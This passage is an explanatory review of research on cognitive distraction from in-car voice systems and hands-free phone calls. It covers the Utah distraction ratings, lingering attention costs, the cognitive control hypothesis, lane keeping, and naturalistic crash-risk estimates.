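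A companion study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* (2014), tested voice systems already on sale. Distraction ratings ranged from 1.7 for Toyota's Entune to 3.7 for Chevrolet's MyLink. Selecting music took an average of 22 seconds with Entune and 43 seconds with MyLink. The six systems ranked in the same order by number of errors as by distraction. Because errors also make tasks longer, a comparison of six systems can't show how much of the load came from the errors themselves and how much from the extra time. Drivers liked the Mercedes system least because it required many steps and exact wording, but it was accurate when they got the wording right, and its rating was in the middle.

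### Ten cars and 257 drivers

In *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2015) tested ten new cars with 257 drivers aged 21 to 70, about 26 to a car. The drivers followed a 2.7-mile residential loop with a speed limit of 25 mph. At set points on the route, a researcher asked them to call a contact, dial their own number or tune the radio by voice. They also drove the loop once with no secondary task and once while doing the OSPAN task.

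The voice systems had a mean rating of 3.34. The Chevrolet Equinox scored lowest, at 2.37, and the Mazda 6 highest, at 4.57. Each car's rating has a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point, so the difference between those two is much too large to be due to chance, but the ratings of many cars in between are too close to tell apart.

The Chevrolet Equinox and Malibu both used MyLink, but the Malibu scored 3.39, a full point higher. Drivers had more trouble getting the Malibu to recognize their speech, and the researchers suspect that road noise and the microphone's position were the cause. If they are right, the same software can be moderately or highly distracting depending on the car. However, different people drove the two cars, and the study didn't test the microphones separately.

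The average of 3.34 is hard to compare with the 2.27 for a hands-free call in 2013, because both the method and the drivers' ages differed. The researchers nevertheless conclude, roughly, that talking to a car is more demanding than talking to a friend. The 2015 rating gives half the weight to the DRT and half to the NASA-TLX, leaving out driving performance and brain signals. The new weights don't explain the gap, since applying them to the 2013 results would lower the rating for a hands-free call to about 2.13 and widen the gap slightly. However, the 2015 drivers were older, with an average age of 44, and age affected the results.

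Although the tasks required only a button press and speech, they also placed visual demands on drivers, who looked at the dashboard more, and at the road and mirrors less, than when they were just driving. Strayer and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to call talking to a car "eyes-free". Drivers may therefore have missed some of the DRT lights because of where they were looking as well as what they were thinking about, although the light was attached to the driver's head to limit this.

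### Age and practice

When they were only driving, the oldest group (54 to 70) took 18.2% longer to respond to the DRT than the youngest (21 to 34). When they were using the voice systems, that gap grew to 29.7%, and the gap in the share of signals they noticed grew from 2.1% to 8.5%. Older drivers also rated the systems as more complex. The researchers point out that people aged 55 to 64 are the most likely to buy a new car, so the drivers who find these systems hardest are also the most likely to own them. The first two Utah studies, whose participants were mostly in their twenties, probably underestimated the load on these buyers.

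To test whether practice helped, the researchers let the drivers take the cars home for five days and then repeated the whole test. The drivers now responded 9.0% faster during voice tasks, compared with 3.5% faster when they were only driving, so practice with the systems helped. But they still responded 41.8% more slowly while using a system than while only driving. The systems that were hardest on the first day were still relatively hard on the last.

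Strayer and colleagues write that people apparently cannot practise the impairment away, but their data don't establish this. Cameras in the cars showed that drivers completed an average of only about 22 voice tasks over the five days, with large differences between people. An owner might do that many in a fortnight of commuting and then keep using the system for years. The researchers reply that people learn most at the beginning, so further practice should bring smaller gains. This is true of many skills, but it doesn't show where the improvement would stop.

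### Residual costs

The researchers had marked when each voice task began and ended, so they could also look at the gaps between tasks, when drivers had nothing to do but drive. They expected responses in the gaps to match those in the drive without a secondary task. Instead, drivers were still slow. The researchers sorted the responses into 3-second bins, counted from the end of the task, and fitted a power function, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens:

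response time in milliseconds = 806 × *n*^(−0.188)

Here *n* is the number of the bin, and the published constants are rounded. The curve gives these times:

- In the first bin, 0 to 3 seconds after the task, 806 × 1 = 806 milliseconds.
- In the third bin, 6 to 9 seconds after it, 806 × 0.814 = about 655 milliseconds.
- In the ninth bin, 24 to 27 seconds after it, 806 × 0.662 = about 533 milliseconds.

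Drivers recovered more in the first 9 seconds than in the next 18. The ninth three-second bin was the last in which their responses were significantly slower than in ordinary driving, hence the widely reported figure of 27 seconds. At 25 mph, a car travels about 990 feet (302 metres) in that time.

The comparison with football fields makes the effect sound larger than it is, because drivers' attention recovered gradually over the 300 metres. If drivers were as slow to brake as they were to press the button, the 273-millisecond difference between the first bin and the ninth would mean travelling about 10 feet further before reacting. That could matter if a child runs into the road, but most of the slowing occurred in the first few seconds. The researchers estimated from response times that the load had fallen to about level 3 on their scale after 9 seconds and to level 2, roughly that of a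 phone call, after 15.

The 27 seconds also depends on how many people took part, because a larger sample can detect a smaller difference. In *The Residual Costs of Multitasking*, Turrill, Coleman and colleagues did the same analysis for 65 drivers using Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana, and found that the distraction lasted 18 seconds. Drivers may have recovered faster after using the phones, or the sample may have been too small to detect the last seconds of distraction. The University of Utah press material links the 27 seconds to highly distracting systems and gives up to 15 seconds for moderately distracting ones, but the curve in the 2015 report combines all ten cars.

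Strayer and colleagues argue that sending a message while stopped at a red light may be unsafe, because the driver may still be distracted and slow to react when the light turns green. However, they measured this lingering distraction in drivers who were already moving, not in drivers pulling away from a light.

### Lingering load or waiting for the next task

Drivers also knew that the researcher beside them would soon give another instruction, and they may have been listening for it during the gaps, which takes some attention. In the drive without a secondary task, they had no instruction to wait for. Part of the difference between the two drives could therefore come from the design of the experiment, and would not affect a driver who has finished a real phone call. However, waiting does not easily explain why drivers reacted steadily faster during the gaps, since people should become more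 expectant as the next instruction approaches.

In a more controlled follow-up, *The persistence of distraction*, Strayer, Castro and colleagues (2022) had people count backwards by ones or threes for 20 seconds and then stop. In the first experiment, 32 people did this while tracking a moving target, with 30 seconds between counting tasks. In the second, 47 people drove a simulator, with gaps of 45 seconds. Responses to the DRT stayed slower than normal for the whole gap in both experiments. The slowing was greater after counting by threes, and greater in heavy traffic.

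The impairment was greater after counting by threes than after counting by ones, which suggests that at least part of it carries over from the task just finished. The two kinds of counting alternated, so people who had just counted by threes were about to do the easier task. If the impairment came mainly from bracing for the next task, it should have been greater after counting by ones. Anticipation may still contribute, since the impairment lasted for the whole gap, whether that was 30 seconds or 45, and the cycle was regular enough for people to learn. Tiredness may also have added to the impairment in the first experiment, where the comparison period without counting came at the start.

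It is less clear what carries over after the task ends. Turrill and colleagues offered two explanations: thoughts about the task may linger and interfere with driving, or drivers may need time to rebuild their picture of the traffic around them. The 2022 study supports the first explanation more than the second. Drivers' pupil size followed the same pattern as their responses, which suggests continued mental effort. They did not look at the road ahead more than usual, which they might have done if they were rebuilding their picture of the traffic.

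These driving experiments share a research group, a test and a method of analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from independent teams would be. Outside the group, White and colleagues found that students responded more slowly during a quiz after using Gemini. This provides some support, but the students were reading code at a desk. There is good evidence that attention does not return the moment a voice task ends, but much weaker evidence for the exact figure of 27 seconds.

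## Why talking impairs some parts of driving and not others

A driver in conversation may be slow to press a button when a light comes on, yet brake promptly when the car ahead suddenly gets closer and hold the lane more steadily than usual. A general shortage of attention should impair all three, so psychologists have looked for what distinguishes the parts of driving that suffer from the parts that don't.

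### Separate channels or a single queue

Multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed from the 1980s, treats attention as several separate resources. Seeing and hearing draw on different resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking, and manual and spoken responses. Two tasks interfere when they need the same resource. Driving is mostly visual, spatial and manual, while conversation is auditory, verbal and vocal, so the theory predicts that talking disrupts driving less than typing does. It still allows for some interference from talking, because both tasks involve thinking and some conversations are about space. Picturing a route from a spoken description, for example, takes the same kind of thinking as judging a gap in traffic.

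According to bottleneck accounts, the limit on doing two tasks at once lies in choosing what to do. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed experiments in which people responded to two signals in quick succession. The closer together the signals came, the longer people took to respond to the second. Pashler concluded that people choose actions one at a time, and probably retrieve memories one at a time too.

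As an invented example, suppose a driver takes 300 milliseconds to choose a reply, and the brake lights ahead come on 100 milliseconds after the driver starts choosing. The decision to brake is then delayed by 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 5 metres. The delay would be the same whether the driver spoke or typed the reply. Simulator experiments have found such a delay in braking, mainly when the cue to respond and the brake lights come within about half a second of each other. A conversation can cause this delay repeatedly because it requires one choice after another.

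When a driver talks, multiple resource theory predicts mild interference that depends on the topic, while a bottleneck theory predicts short delays whenever the driver is deciding what to say. Neither readily explains why the same conversation would delay one response but not another. If a bottleneck delays every choice, for example, it should also delay emergency braking.

### Practised and unpractised responses

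In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engström, Markkula and Victor (2017) proposed that load impairs the parts of driving that need cognitive control and leaves automatic parts alone. They call this the cognitive control hypothesis. Cognitive control is the deliberate effort people need when a task is new or when the right response keeps changing. A response becomes automatic only if the person has practised it a lot and the same signal has nearly always called for the same action.

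The Detection Response Task (DRT) does not meet the practice condition, because few participants have done it before. Drivers see brake lights constantly, but these do not meet the consistency condition, because drivers often need only to ease off the accelerator or do nothing. A car that is rapidly growing in the windscreen, by contrast, nearly always requires braking.

| Part of driving | Well practised? | Same response nearly every time? | Predicted effect of load |
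|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the DRT button | No | Yes | Slower |
| Braking when brake lights come on | Yes | No | Slower |
| Braking for a car that looms closer | Yes | Yes | None |
| Keeping to the lane on a straight, calm road | Yes | Yes | None, or an improvement |
| Keeping to the lane in gusts of wind | Less | No | Worse |

According to a theory of how the brain selects responses, practice strengthens the neural pathway between a signal and a response, and cognitive control can temporarily boost a weak pathway. If people can boost only one task at a time, a driver who is busy with a conversation has to drive by habit.

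*Mind off driving* (Nilsson, 2018) gives the example of drivers on a test track who judged whether a gap in traffic was long enough to turn left. On a dry road, doing a mental task made no difference to the gaps they accepted. On a wet road, drivers without the task waited for longer gaps, while those doing it accepted the same gaps as on the dry road. The drivers doing the task kept a habit that suited ordinary conditions and did not adjust it for the wet road.

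The hypothesis could easily become circular. If researchers called a response automatic only because load had not impaired it, no result could count against the hypothesis. They can avoid this by using how much practice people have had and how consistent the signal is to predict whether load will impair the response before they test it. That works for extreme cases such as the DRT and looming. For intermediate tasks such as merging onto a motorway, Nilsson points out that nobody has a validated method for determining how much control the task requires.

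### A model of braking

In *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses* (2018), Engström, Markkula and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a computer model to explain why load delayed braking by 50 milliseconds in some experiments and by 1,500 in others. An earlier analysis of six studies had found that most of the variation depended on the time headway, the number of seconds between the two cars when the one in front began to brake. Load had little effect when the cars were close and a large effect when they were far apart.

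In the model, evidence for braking builds up until it reaches a threshold of 1, at which point the driver brakes. The evidence, *A*, changes at this rate:

change in *A* per second = 174 × *L* − 0.1 × *b* + *c* + noise

- *L* is looming, the speed at which the image of the car ahead widens on the driver's retina, in radians per second.
- *b* is the brake light, which counts as 1 once it is on.
- *c* is the boost from cognitive control. It is 0.41 for a driver who is only driving and 0 for one under load.
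- The noise makes response times vary from one occasion to the next.

The researchers chose the numbers that best fitted the results of the six studies. Looming depends on the width of the car ahead (*W*), the gap (*d*) and the speed at which the gap is closing (*v*): *L* = *Wv* / (*d*² + *W*²/4). At the same closing speed, halving the gap makes looming almost four times as strong.

A driver without a secondary task starts accumulating evidence at once, because the boost is there from the moment the brake lights come on. A driver under load has to wait for the car ahead to grow. By looming alone, *A* reaches the threshold when the car's image has widened by about a third of a degree, which happens soon if the car is close and much later if it is far away. This table compares the model, without the noise, with the trend in the real experiments. The model assumes that both cars start at 85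 km/h and that the one in front brakes hard:

| Time headway | Source | Braking time, only driving | Braking time under load | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Model | 0.73 s | 0.85 s | 0.12 s |
| 1 second | Experiments | 0.73 s | 0.77 s | 0.04 s |
| 2.5 seconds | Model | 1.49 s | 2.11 s | 0.62 s |
| 2.5 seconds | Experiments | 1.40 s | 2.09 s | 0.69 s |

So a looming car still triggers braking under load, because its pathway is strong enough to reach the threshold without help. But the driver no longer responds early to the brake lights, so braking starts later.

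The fit shows that the mechanism could produce the results, which is all the researchers set out to show, but not that drivers' brains work this way. The researchers fitted the model to averages from only six studies and had to estimate some of the headways. The best-fitting weight for the brake light was also slightly negative, so in this version the light itself contributes nothing useful. All the benefit comes from the boost, which the model adds directly to the evidence. In the theory, the boost strengthens the brake-light pathway instead.

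If the model is right, many experiments on braking and phone calls, including some of the Utah work, overstate how much load delays braking in everyday driving. Participants who follow a car that brakes again and again learn to watch for its brake lights, which helps them brake sooner when they are not distracted. Engström and colleagues expect load to cause a smaller delay on ordinary journeys, where even undistracted drivers are rarely waiting for the car ahead to brake.

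### What happens when the braking is a surprise

Nilsson tested this with a memory task in which people hear a series of digits and repeat the one they heard one or two places earlier. The task slowed DRT responses in 16 people driving a simulator. Another 24 people drove for about 40 minutes before a car overtook them and suddenly braked. The task made no measurable difference to how soon they lifted off the accelerator or braked. But each driver could be surprised only once, and with 24 people spread over three conditions, the experiment could not rule out a small delay.

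Other experiments varied only whether drivers had a clue that a hazard was coming. In a simulator study, Baumann and others hid an obstacle behind a bend and sometimes placed a warning sign before it. Load delayed the response of drivers who had seen the sign, but not of those who had no warning and just reacted to the obstacle. Muttart and others switched off the brake lights of the car ahead and also found that load impaired braking only when something further up the road indicated the danger.

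Nilsson concludes that researchers should not use DRT results to claim that distracted drivers are slower to take evasive action. That is a fair reading of the evidence on sudden looming. But good drivers avoid most emergencies by noticing the clue, which drivers under load failed to use.

### Narrowed scanning and inattentional blindness

Drivers under cognitive load look straight ahead more and to the sides less. On a quiet motorway this may do little harm, and could even help a driver notice the car in front. It may do more harm at a junction, where danger can come from the side.

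In another of Nilsson's experiments, 36 people drove repeatedly past an intersection and a hidden exit. Those doing the memory task skipped some glances to the side and did not make up for them afterwards, but they made the rest at the usual places, so load did not delay their glances. When the memory task became harder while a driver was looking at the road ahead, the driver tended to keep looking there for longer. Drivers who were looking to the side when it became harder looked back at the road as quickly as usual.

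This fits the cognitive control hypothesis if looking ahead is habitual and looking away from the road takes effort. Nilsson also suggests that drivers may postpone thinking about the memory task until their eyes are back on the road. Either way, a driver could miss a cyclist because the hard part of a conversation came just when they needed to glance sideways.

Drivers may fail to notice something in plain view, even when they look directly at it, because their attention is elsewhere. This is called inattentional blindness. In a simulator experiment published in 2003, Strayer, Drews and Johnston found that drivers on a hands-free phone were worse at recognising billboards afterwards, including ones they had looked at directly. However, a recognition test can't fully distinguish failing to notice a billboard from forgetting it.

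### Why steadier driving is not always safer

Cognitive load often makes drivers keep to their lane more steadily. Medeiros-Ward (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, found that this depends on wind. In a simulator, 24 people steered along a straight motorway at a fixed 68 mph, with or without counting backwards by threes. Counting reduced the variation in their lane position by 24% in calm conditions but increased it by 8% in gusty crosswinds. In a second experiment with 27 people, a memory task reduced the variation by 24% in calm conditions and increased it by 19% in the strongest gusts.

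Medeiros-Ward proposes that experienced drivers steer automatically on a predictable road and steer worse when they think about it, as skilled typists slow down when they attend to their fingers. A secondary task keeps their attention off the steering. Gusts are unpredictable, so correcting for them takes attention that the secondary task has used up. The result counts against a simple bottleneck, in which drivers would have to alternate between steering and counting and would steer worse with or without wind. However, wind does not always reverse the effect. In other simulator experiments with side winds, drivers told to hold a steady position kept their lane more steadily under load and matched their steering more closely to the gusts.

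Mental effort also raises arousal, which may improve lane keeping by making drivers quicker to correct small drifts. Slides from VTTI, Virginia Tech's transportation institute, suggest that the reverse could happen in drowsy drivers, whose low arousal makes them less responsive. Looking straight ahead may also help, because drivers see the lane more clearly and tend to steer towards what they are looking at. *Is Improved Lane Keeping during Cognitive Load Caused by Increased Physical Arousal* (Li, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) tracked 27 drivers through a hard memory task. Arousal and gaze changed first, then the number of small steering corrections, and then lane position. The paper concluded that both arousal and gaze probably play a part.

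A driver can weave less and still have a smaller safety margin. *Does Cognitive Distraction Improve or Degrade Lane Keeping Performance?* (Li, Merat and colleagues, 2018) calculated how long a car would take to cross the edge of its lane if it carried on as it was going. For 32 drivers, the hardest memory task reduced the variation in lane position but cut this time by about three-quarters of a second, from roughly 6 seconds to a little over 5. Drivers made more small steering corrections, and the car's sideways acceleration tended to be higher, although its sideways speed did not change. The paper suggests that drivers stayed within a narrower band by correcting more often and more sharply.

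None of the drivers came close to leaving the lane, and the reduction was statistically significant with only some ways of calculating the time. The result is therefore modest evidence of a smaller margin, but it shows that two reasonable measures of the same steering can give opposite results. Steering is also less automatic when a driver has just taken over from an automated system. *Cognitive Load During Automation Affects Gaze Behaviours* (Wilkie, Mole and Giles, 2019) found that load impaired steering at that point.

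### Speaking and listening

In the 2013 Utah ratings, listening to the radio or an audiobook was less distracting than a phone call. A bottleneck would explain this, since a listener doesn't have to choose words or search memory for an answer.

Researchers at Fujita Health University in Japan compared speaking and listening by measuring eye movements. In the experiment, which Suzuki, Suzuki and Uehara (2025) describe in *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior*, 30 adults sat with their chins on a rest and moved their eyes from the centre of a screen to a dot that appeared in one of eight places. On separate days they did this while answering questions, while listening to a novel, and with no other task. The questions ranged from the capital of Italy to the colour of the shirt they had worn the day before. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

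| Stage of the eye movement | Answering questions | Listening | No other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to move | 280 | 260 | 261 |
| Reaching the dot | 260 | 142 | 161 |
| Settling on the dot | 1,227 | 493 | 549 |

Listening made no measurable difference at any stage. Talking had its largest effect on settling, which took more than twice as long. The delay in starting to move is much less certain. Talking differed from each of the other two conditions by only about 20 milliseconds, little more than the 17 milliseconds between eye-tracker readings, and neither difference was statistically significant in pairwise comparisons.

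Nobody was driving, so the experiment can't show how much later a driver would brake. It also can't separate the effect of finding an answer from the effect of speaking. Moving the jaw on a chin rest might shift the head slightly and disturb the recording, which could explain some of the longer settling times.

The experiment also doesn't show that listening is always harmless, because the participants didn't have to remember the novel or answer questions about it and may have paid it little attention. Suzuki and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who listened in order to answer trivia questions were slower to move their attention and their eyes. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which just understanding speech made simulated driving worse. A driver who asks for directions has to use the answer, so listening to it is probably more demanding than having the radio on.

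### Passengers who can see the road

A passenger can change the conversation when the driving gets harder. That may be why drivers in the 2008 simulator experiment by Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer found their exit more reliably with a passenger than on a hands-free phone. According to the University of Utah's *Drivers distracted more by cell phones than by passengers*, passengers often talked about the surrounding traffic, which could help the driver notice it. When the driving became more complicated, drivers seemed to simplify their speech, using fewer syllables per word. Drivers also talked more on the phone than to a passenger, and the researchers speculated that they were trying to control the conversation to avoid the effort of listening.

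Passengers in the 2013 Utah study could give much less of this kind of help, because they could not see the DRT light and following a single car along a motorway gave them little to point out. The study shows that conversation with a passenger is demanding in itself, which is consistent with the finding that a passenger can make up for some of that demand on a journey with exits to find.

But passengers don't always help. In *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008) found that people drove worst with an ordinary passenger, and no differently with a "blind" passenger than with none. They suspect that the conversation topic (holidays) and participants' casual attitude affected the result. A passenger who can see the road may still be too absorbed in a story to look at it.

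*Driving while conversing* describes an experiment that tested whether someone has to be in the car to have a good passenger's advantage. The researchers used a phone modified to give warning tones during the call. Conversations on it came to resemble those with a passenger, and people drove nearly as well as drivers who were not talking. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from adjusting the conversation to the road, which a remote speaker can also do if signaled when the driver is busy.

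## Whether hands-free conversation raises crash risk

In experiments, people drive worse while talking on a phone. Studies of everyday driving have mostly found no increase in crashes during hands-free calls, but they include very few crashes that happened during such calls.

*Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (Caird et al., 2018) combined 93 experimental studies with 4,382 participants. Drivers talking on a phone, whether hand-held or hands-free, reacted more slowly, missed more signals and had more collisions than people who were only driving. These effects were moderate, and talking to a passenger had similar effects. Drivers did little to compensate by slowing down or leaving a bigger gap.

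A naturalistic driving study records volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors, so the drivers choose when to talk. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) used data from SHRP 2, the largest such study then available, which recorded 3,593 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013.

### How an odds ratio works

Researchers watch the video from just before each crash and note what the driver was doing. They do the same for short samples of ordinary driving, called control periods. The odds ratio is the odds of an activity just before crashes divided by its odds in the control periods. These SHRP 2 counts are for hand-held phones, because hands-free calls were much rarer:

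| | Talking on a hand-held phone | No secondary task |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 34 | 235 |
| Control periods | 626 | 9,420 |

The odds that a driver was talking were 34 / 235, or 0.145, before crashes and 626 / 9,420, or 0.066, in ordinary driving. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.2. If talking had no association with crashing, the ratio would be 1, and there would have been about 16 crashes with a talking driver instead of 34.

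An association between phone use and crashes can have other causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, notes in its *Distracted driving* overview that the drivers who used phones most in one study also had the most crashes and near-crashes. These drivers may have been riskier even when they weren't using a phone.

### Young's corrections

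Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, reconstructed the counts in the table to check an odds ratio of 2.2 that Dingus and others published in 2016. In 18 of the 34 crashes, the driver was doing something else as well as talking, but the comparison group contained only drivers with no secondary task. This is selection bias, because the researchers chose the two groups by different rules.

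Excluding the drivers who had an extra task leaves 16 crashes and 534 control periods, and lowers the odds ratio to 1.2. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.67 to 2.0. The odds ratio was 7.8 for drivers who were talking and had an extra task, so most of the apparent danger of talking came from these drivers.

Young also removed every record in which the driver made an error, such as speeding, cutting a corner or failing to give way. Young argues that these errors confound the comparison because they are linked to both talking and crashing. Removing these records lowered the odds ratio to between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the method.

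This correction is less convincing. In ordinary driving, errors were almost as common with no secondary task (8%) as during a call (9%), so they can hardly have distorted the comparison much. If a conversation makes a driver miss a stop sign, removing crashes that involve missed stop signs also removes the harm the study is meant to measure. Young replies that errors tend to begin before short secondary tasks, but a phone call usually lasts minutes. The correction also leaves at most 11 crashes in which the driver was talking.

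Young combined these results with seven earlier estimates and found a risk ratio of 0.72 for phone conversations of all kinds, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.88. This would mean that talking prevents crashes if the estimate were unbiased. Combining studies reduces only the effect of chance, so if drivers in all of them chose safer moments to talk, the combined figure has the same bias.

### Estimates for hands-free calls

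Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance*, recorded 204 drivers for about a month each. They recruited only people who said they talked on a phone while driving every day, and used phone records to confirm when calls took place. They compared 342 safety-critical events, including crashes, near-crashes and milder conflicts, with 2,308 control periods. They also calculated a rate ratio, the number of events per minute of talking divided by the number per minute of driving without using a phone.

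Dingus and colleagues (2019), in *The prevalence of and crash risk associated with primarily cognitive secondary tasks*, counted only actual crashes. Their SHRP 2 sample had 3,454 drivers, 905 crashes and 19,732 control periods. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV gives the study's odds ratio for hands-free calls as 0.40, but the confidence interval is so wide that the estimate must be based on only about two crashes.

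| Study | Kind of call | Compared with | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch and colleagues | Headset or other portable device | Driving without using a phone | 1.19 (rate ratio) | 0.55–2.57 |
| Fitch and colleagues | Headset or other portable device | Driving with no secondary task | 0.73 | 0.36–1.47 |
| Fitch and colleagues | System built into the car | Driving without using a phone | 0.61 (rate ratio) | 0.27–1.41 |
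| Fitch and colleagues | System built into the car | Driving with no secondary task | 0.71 | 0.30–1.66 |
| Dingus and colleagues | Any hands-free call | Undistracted driving | 0.40 | 0.10–1.63 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these studies shows that hands-free calls raise or lower crash risk. In Fitch and colleagues' data, talking on a hand-held phone had a similar odds ratio, 0.79. Handling a phone was riskier, with a rate ratio of 2.93. Any safety benefit of going hands-free therefore seems to come from handling the phone less. Drivers still handled a phone during more than half of the hands-free calls the researchers checked, so they did not always get that benefit.

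Owens and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison with a case-crossover analysis, which compares drivers with themselves. They matched each of 566 crashes to up to four moments in the previous three months when the same person was driving at a similar time of day and speed, in similar traffic, weather and light. Hands-free calls appeared in only 2 crashes and 25 control periods, too few to produce an estimate in the main analysis.

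A secondary analysis compared hands-free calls with all other driving and found a statistically significant odds ratio of 0.09, which would mean that hands-free calls prevent about nine in ten crashes. Owens and colleagues advise treating this result with great caution. Ignoring the matching changes the odds ratio to 0.24 for the same counts, so the size of the apparent benefit depends heavily on the method.

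### Why analyses of the same drivers disagree

The IIHS overview lists three analyses of SHRP 2 that found a higher crash risk when drivers talked on a phone, though one found this only for drivers aged 16 to 29. Two other analyses found no significant increase for hand-held calls.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Dingus and colleagues found that tasks that were mainly cognitive, taken together, raised the odds of a crash compared with "model driving", in which the driver appeared alert, attentive and sober. The same tasks did not raise the odds compared with all driving, which includes driving while texting or drowsy. Most of these tasks were conversations with passengers, so the result provides little evidence about phones.

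The result also depends on which events count as crashes. IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* reports a significant association between talking on a phone and crashes only when the analysis excluded low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb.

Studies from 1997 and 2005 used phone records and found a much higher risk, with being on the phone roughly quadrupling the chance of a crash. The 1997 study found no sign that hands-free phones were safer. It compared phone use in the minutes before each crash with phone use at the same time the day before. When Owens and colleagues tried this with SHRP 2, only 9% of the drivers had been on the road at that time the day before, compared with 50% in the 1997 study. They suspect that some people in the older studies were not driving during the comparison period, which would make the fourfold figure unreliable.

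### Choosing when to talk

In most experiments, the researcher decides when the driver talks. On an ordinary journey, drivers can wait until the road is quiet, which could keep crashes down even if talking impairs their driving. SWOV offers this as one possible reason the experimental results differ from the crash data.

Some evidence suggests that drivers do this. Risteska (2018), in *Exploration of naturalistic driving data*, found that drivers were less likely to take up secondary tasks when the surroundings were visually demanding. According to Automotive Fleet, another naturalistic study found that cars travelled 5 to 6 mph slower around the start of a call than at other times. Drivers may have slowed down to make the call, or called because they were already going slowly.

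Once they are talking, drivers seem to adjust their driving very little. Fitch and colleagues found that drivers mostly did not slow down, which agrees with Caird and colleagues' finding from experiments. Another vehicle was close behind during 12.3% of the conversations but only 6.2% of the control periods. The drivers may have been falling behind the traffic or talking in denser traffic. The second explanation would count against the idea that drivers wait for easy conditions before they talk.

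Matching, which compares drivers with themselves in similar conditions, is a better test because it should reveal any large risk hidden by easy conditions. For hand-held conversation, Owens and colleagues found a matched odds ratio of only 1.16, though the interval ran from 0.50 to 2.70. The matching was also coarse, since it grouped traffic into three densities and did not account for whether a driver had paused the conversation ten seconds before a difficult turn.

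Drivers also do not always limit risky behaviour to safer moments. IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026) reports that, in free-flowing traffic, drivers handled their phones more the further they exceeded the speed limit. Handling a phone is different from talking hands-free, but the result is a reason not to assume drivers judge these risks well.

### Staying alert and looking ahead

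Dingus suggested to Insurance Journal that drivers on hands-free calls look ahead more, stay more alert on long trips and are less likely to text. Less texting could explain why they crash less than drivers in general, but it cannot explain a low odds ratio relative to drivers with no secondary task, because those drivers are not texting either.

The evidence on rear-end crashes fits the idea that drivers look ahead more while talking on a phone. In Fitch and colleagues' study, drivers looked away from the road less while talking on a hand-held phone. Owens and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis of early SHRP 2 data that found an odds ratio of only 0.1 for hitting, or nearly hitting, the vehicle in front while talking on a phone. This result would also be expected under the cognitive control hypothesis, since a driver under load can still brake for a looming car.

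If looking ahead protects drivers, it should help less when the danger comes from the side or the car drifts off the road. For crashes in which the car left the road, Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.83 for hand-held conversation, but the interval, from 0.60 to 5.61, is too wide to show whether conversation raised or lowered the risk. They had too few junction crashes to analyse separately. Fitch and colleagues found that drivers scanned junctions properly in 35% of the conversations and 38% of the control periods, which is little sign of the narrowed scanning seen in experiments.

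Alertness probably matters most on long, dull journeys. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that lorry drivers had about half as many safety incidents during hands-free phone tasks. A conversation may help keep a tired driver awake, but a rested driver in a busy town would not get that benefit.

### What cameras cannot record

Because cameras cannot record how hard a driver is thinking, a chat about dinner and an argument about money both count simply as calls. If only demanding conversations are dangerous, averaging them with easy ones makes the danger look smaller.

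Some drivers in the comparison group may also be distracted, because "no secondary task" means only that no task was visible. Including daydreamers in that group makes calls look safer than they would if callers were compared with fully attentive drivers.

Researchers can also overlook calls, because a driver listening silently to a speakerphone may appear to be only driving. Fitch and colleagues had phone records to help identify calls, but Owens and colleagues had to rely on video.

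### How many crashes chance would produce

According to Insurance Journal, none of the 275 more serious crashes that Dingus and colleagues analysed involved a hands-free system. This sounds reassuring, but SWOV reports that hands-free calls took up only 0.9% of driving time. If people on those calls were exactly as likely to crash as everyone else, the expected number of serious crashes would be:

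275 × 0.009 = 2.5

The probability of seeing none would be (1 − 0.009)^275, or about 8%, so a result of zero is quite possible even if hands-free calls make no difference to safety.

If hands-free calls doubled the odds of a serious crash, we would expect about 5 such crashes during these calls, and the probability of seeing none would be less than 1%. Observing none is therefore some evidence against a doubling, but the count depends on how researchers classified the calls. Owens and colleagues, who also used SHRP 2, counted one moderate or severe crash during a speakerphone call. If the risk were doubled, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 4%.

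The calculation also assumes that people make calls in conditions of average danger. If they call in conditions where serious crashes are half as likely, and calling doubles the risk, the expected number is again 2.5, so a count of zero would not be surprising.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in risk as small as 50%, a study would need about 4,000 serious crashes, more than 14 times as many as Dingus and colleagues had. Calls may be more common now, which would reduce the number needed. The IIHS overview cites a government estimate that 5.8% of drivers are using a phone at any moment and 1.9% are talking on a hand-held one. If the remaining 4% or so are on hands-free calls, about 900 serious crashes would be enough.

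The road data make it unlikely that an ordinary hands-free call, made when the driver chooses, is as dangerous as texting or quadruples the risk of a crash. The data are still consistent with an increase of a fifth or even a half, or a larger one in particular situations such as turning across traffic. They include no fatal crashes, and drivers under 25 accounted for 55% of the crashes that Owens and colleagues studied.

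### Recent data and AI agents

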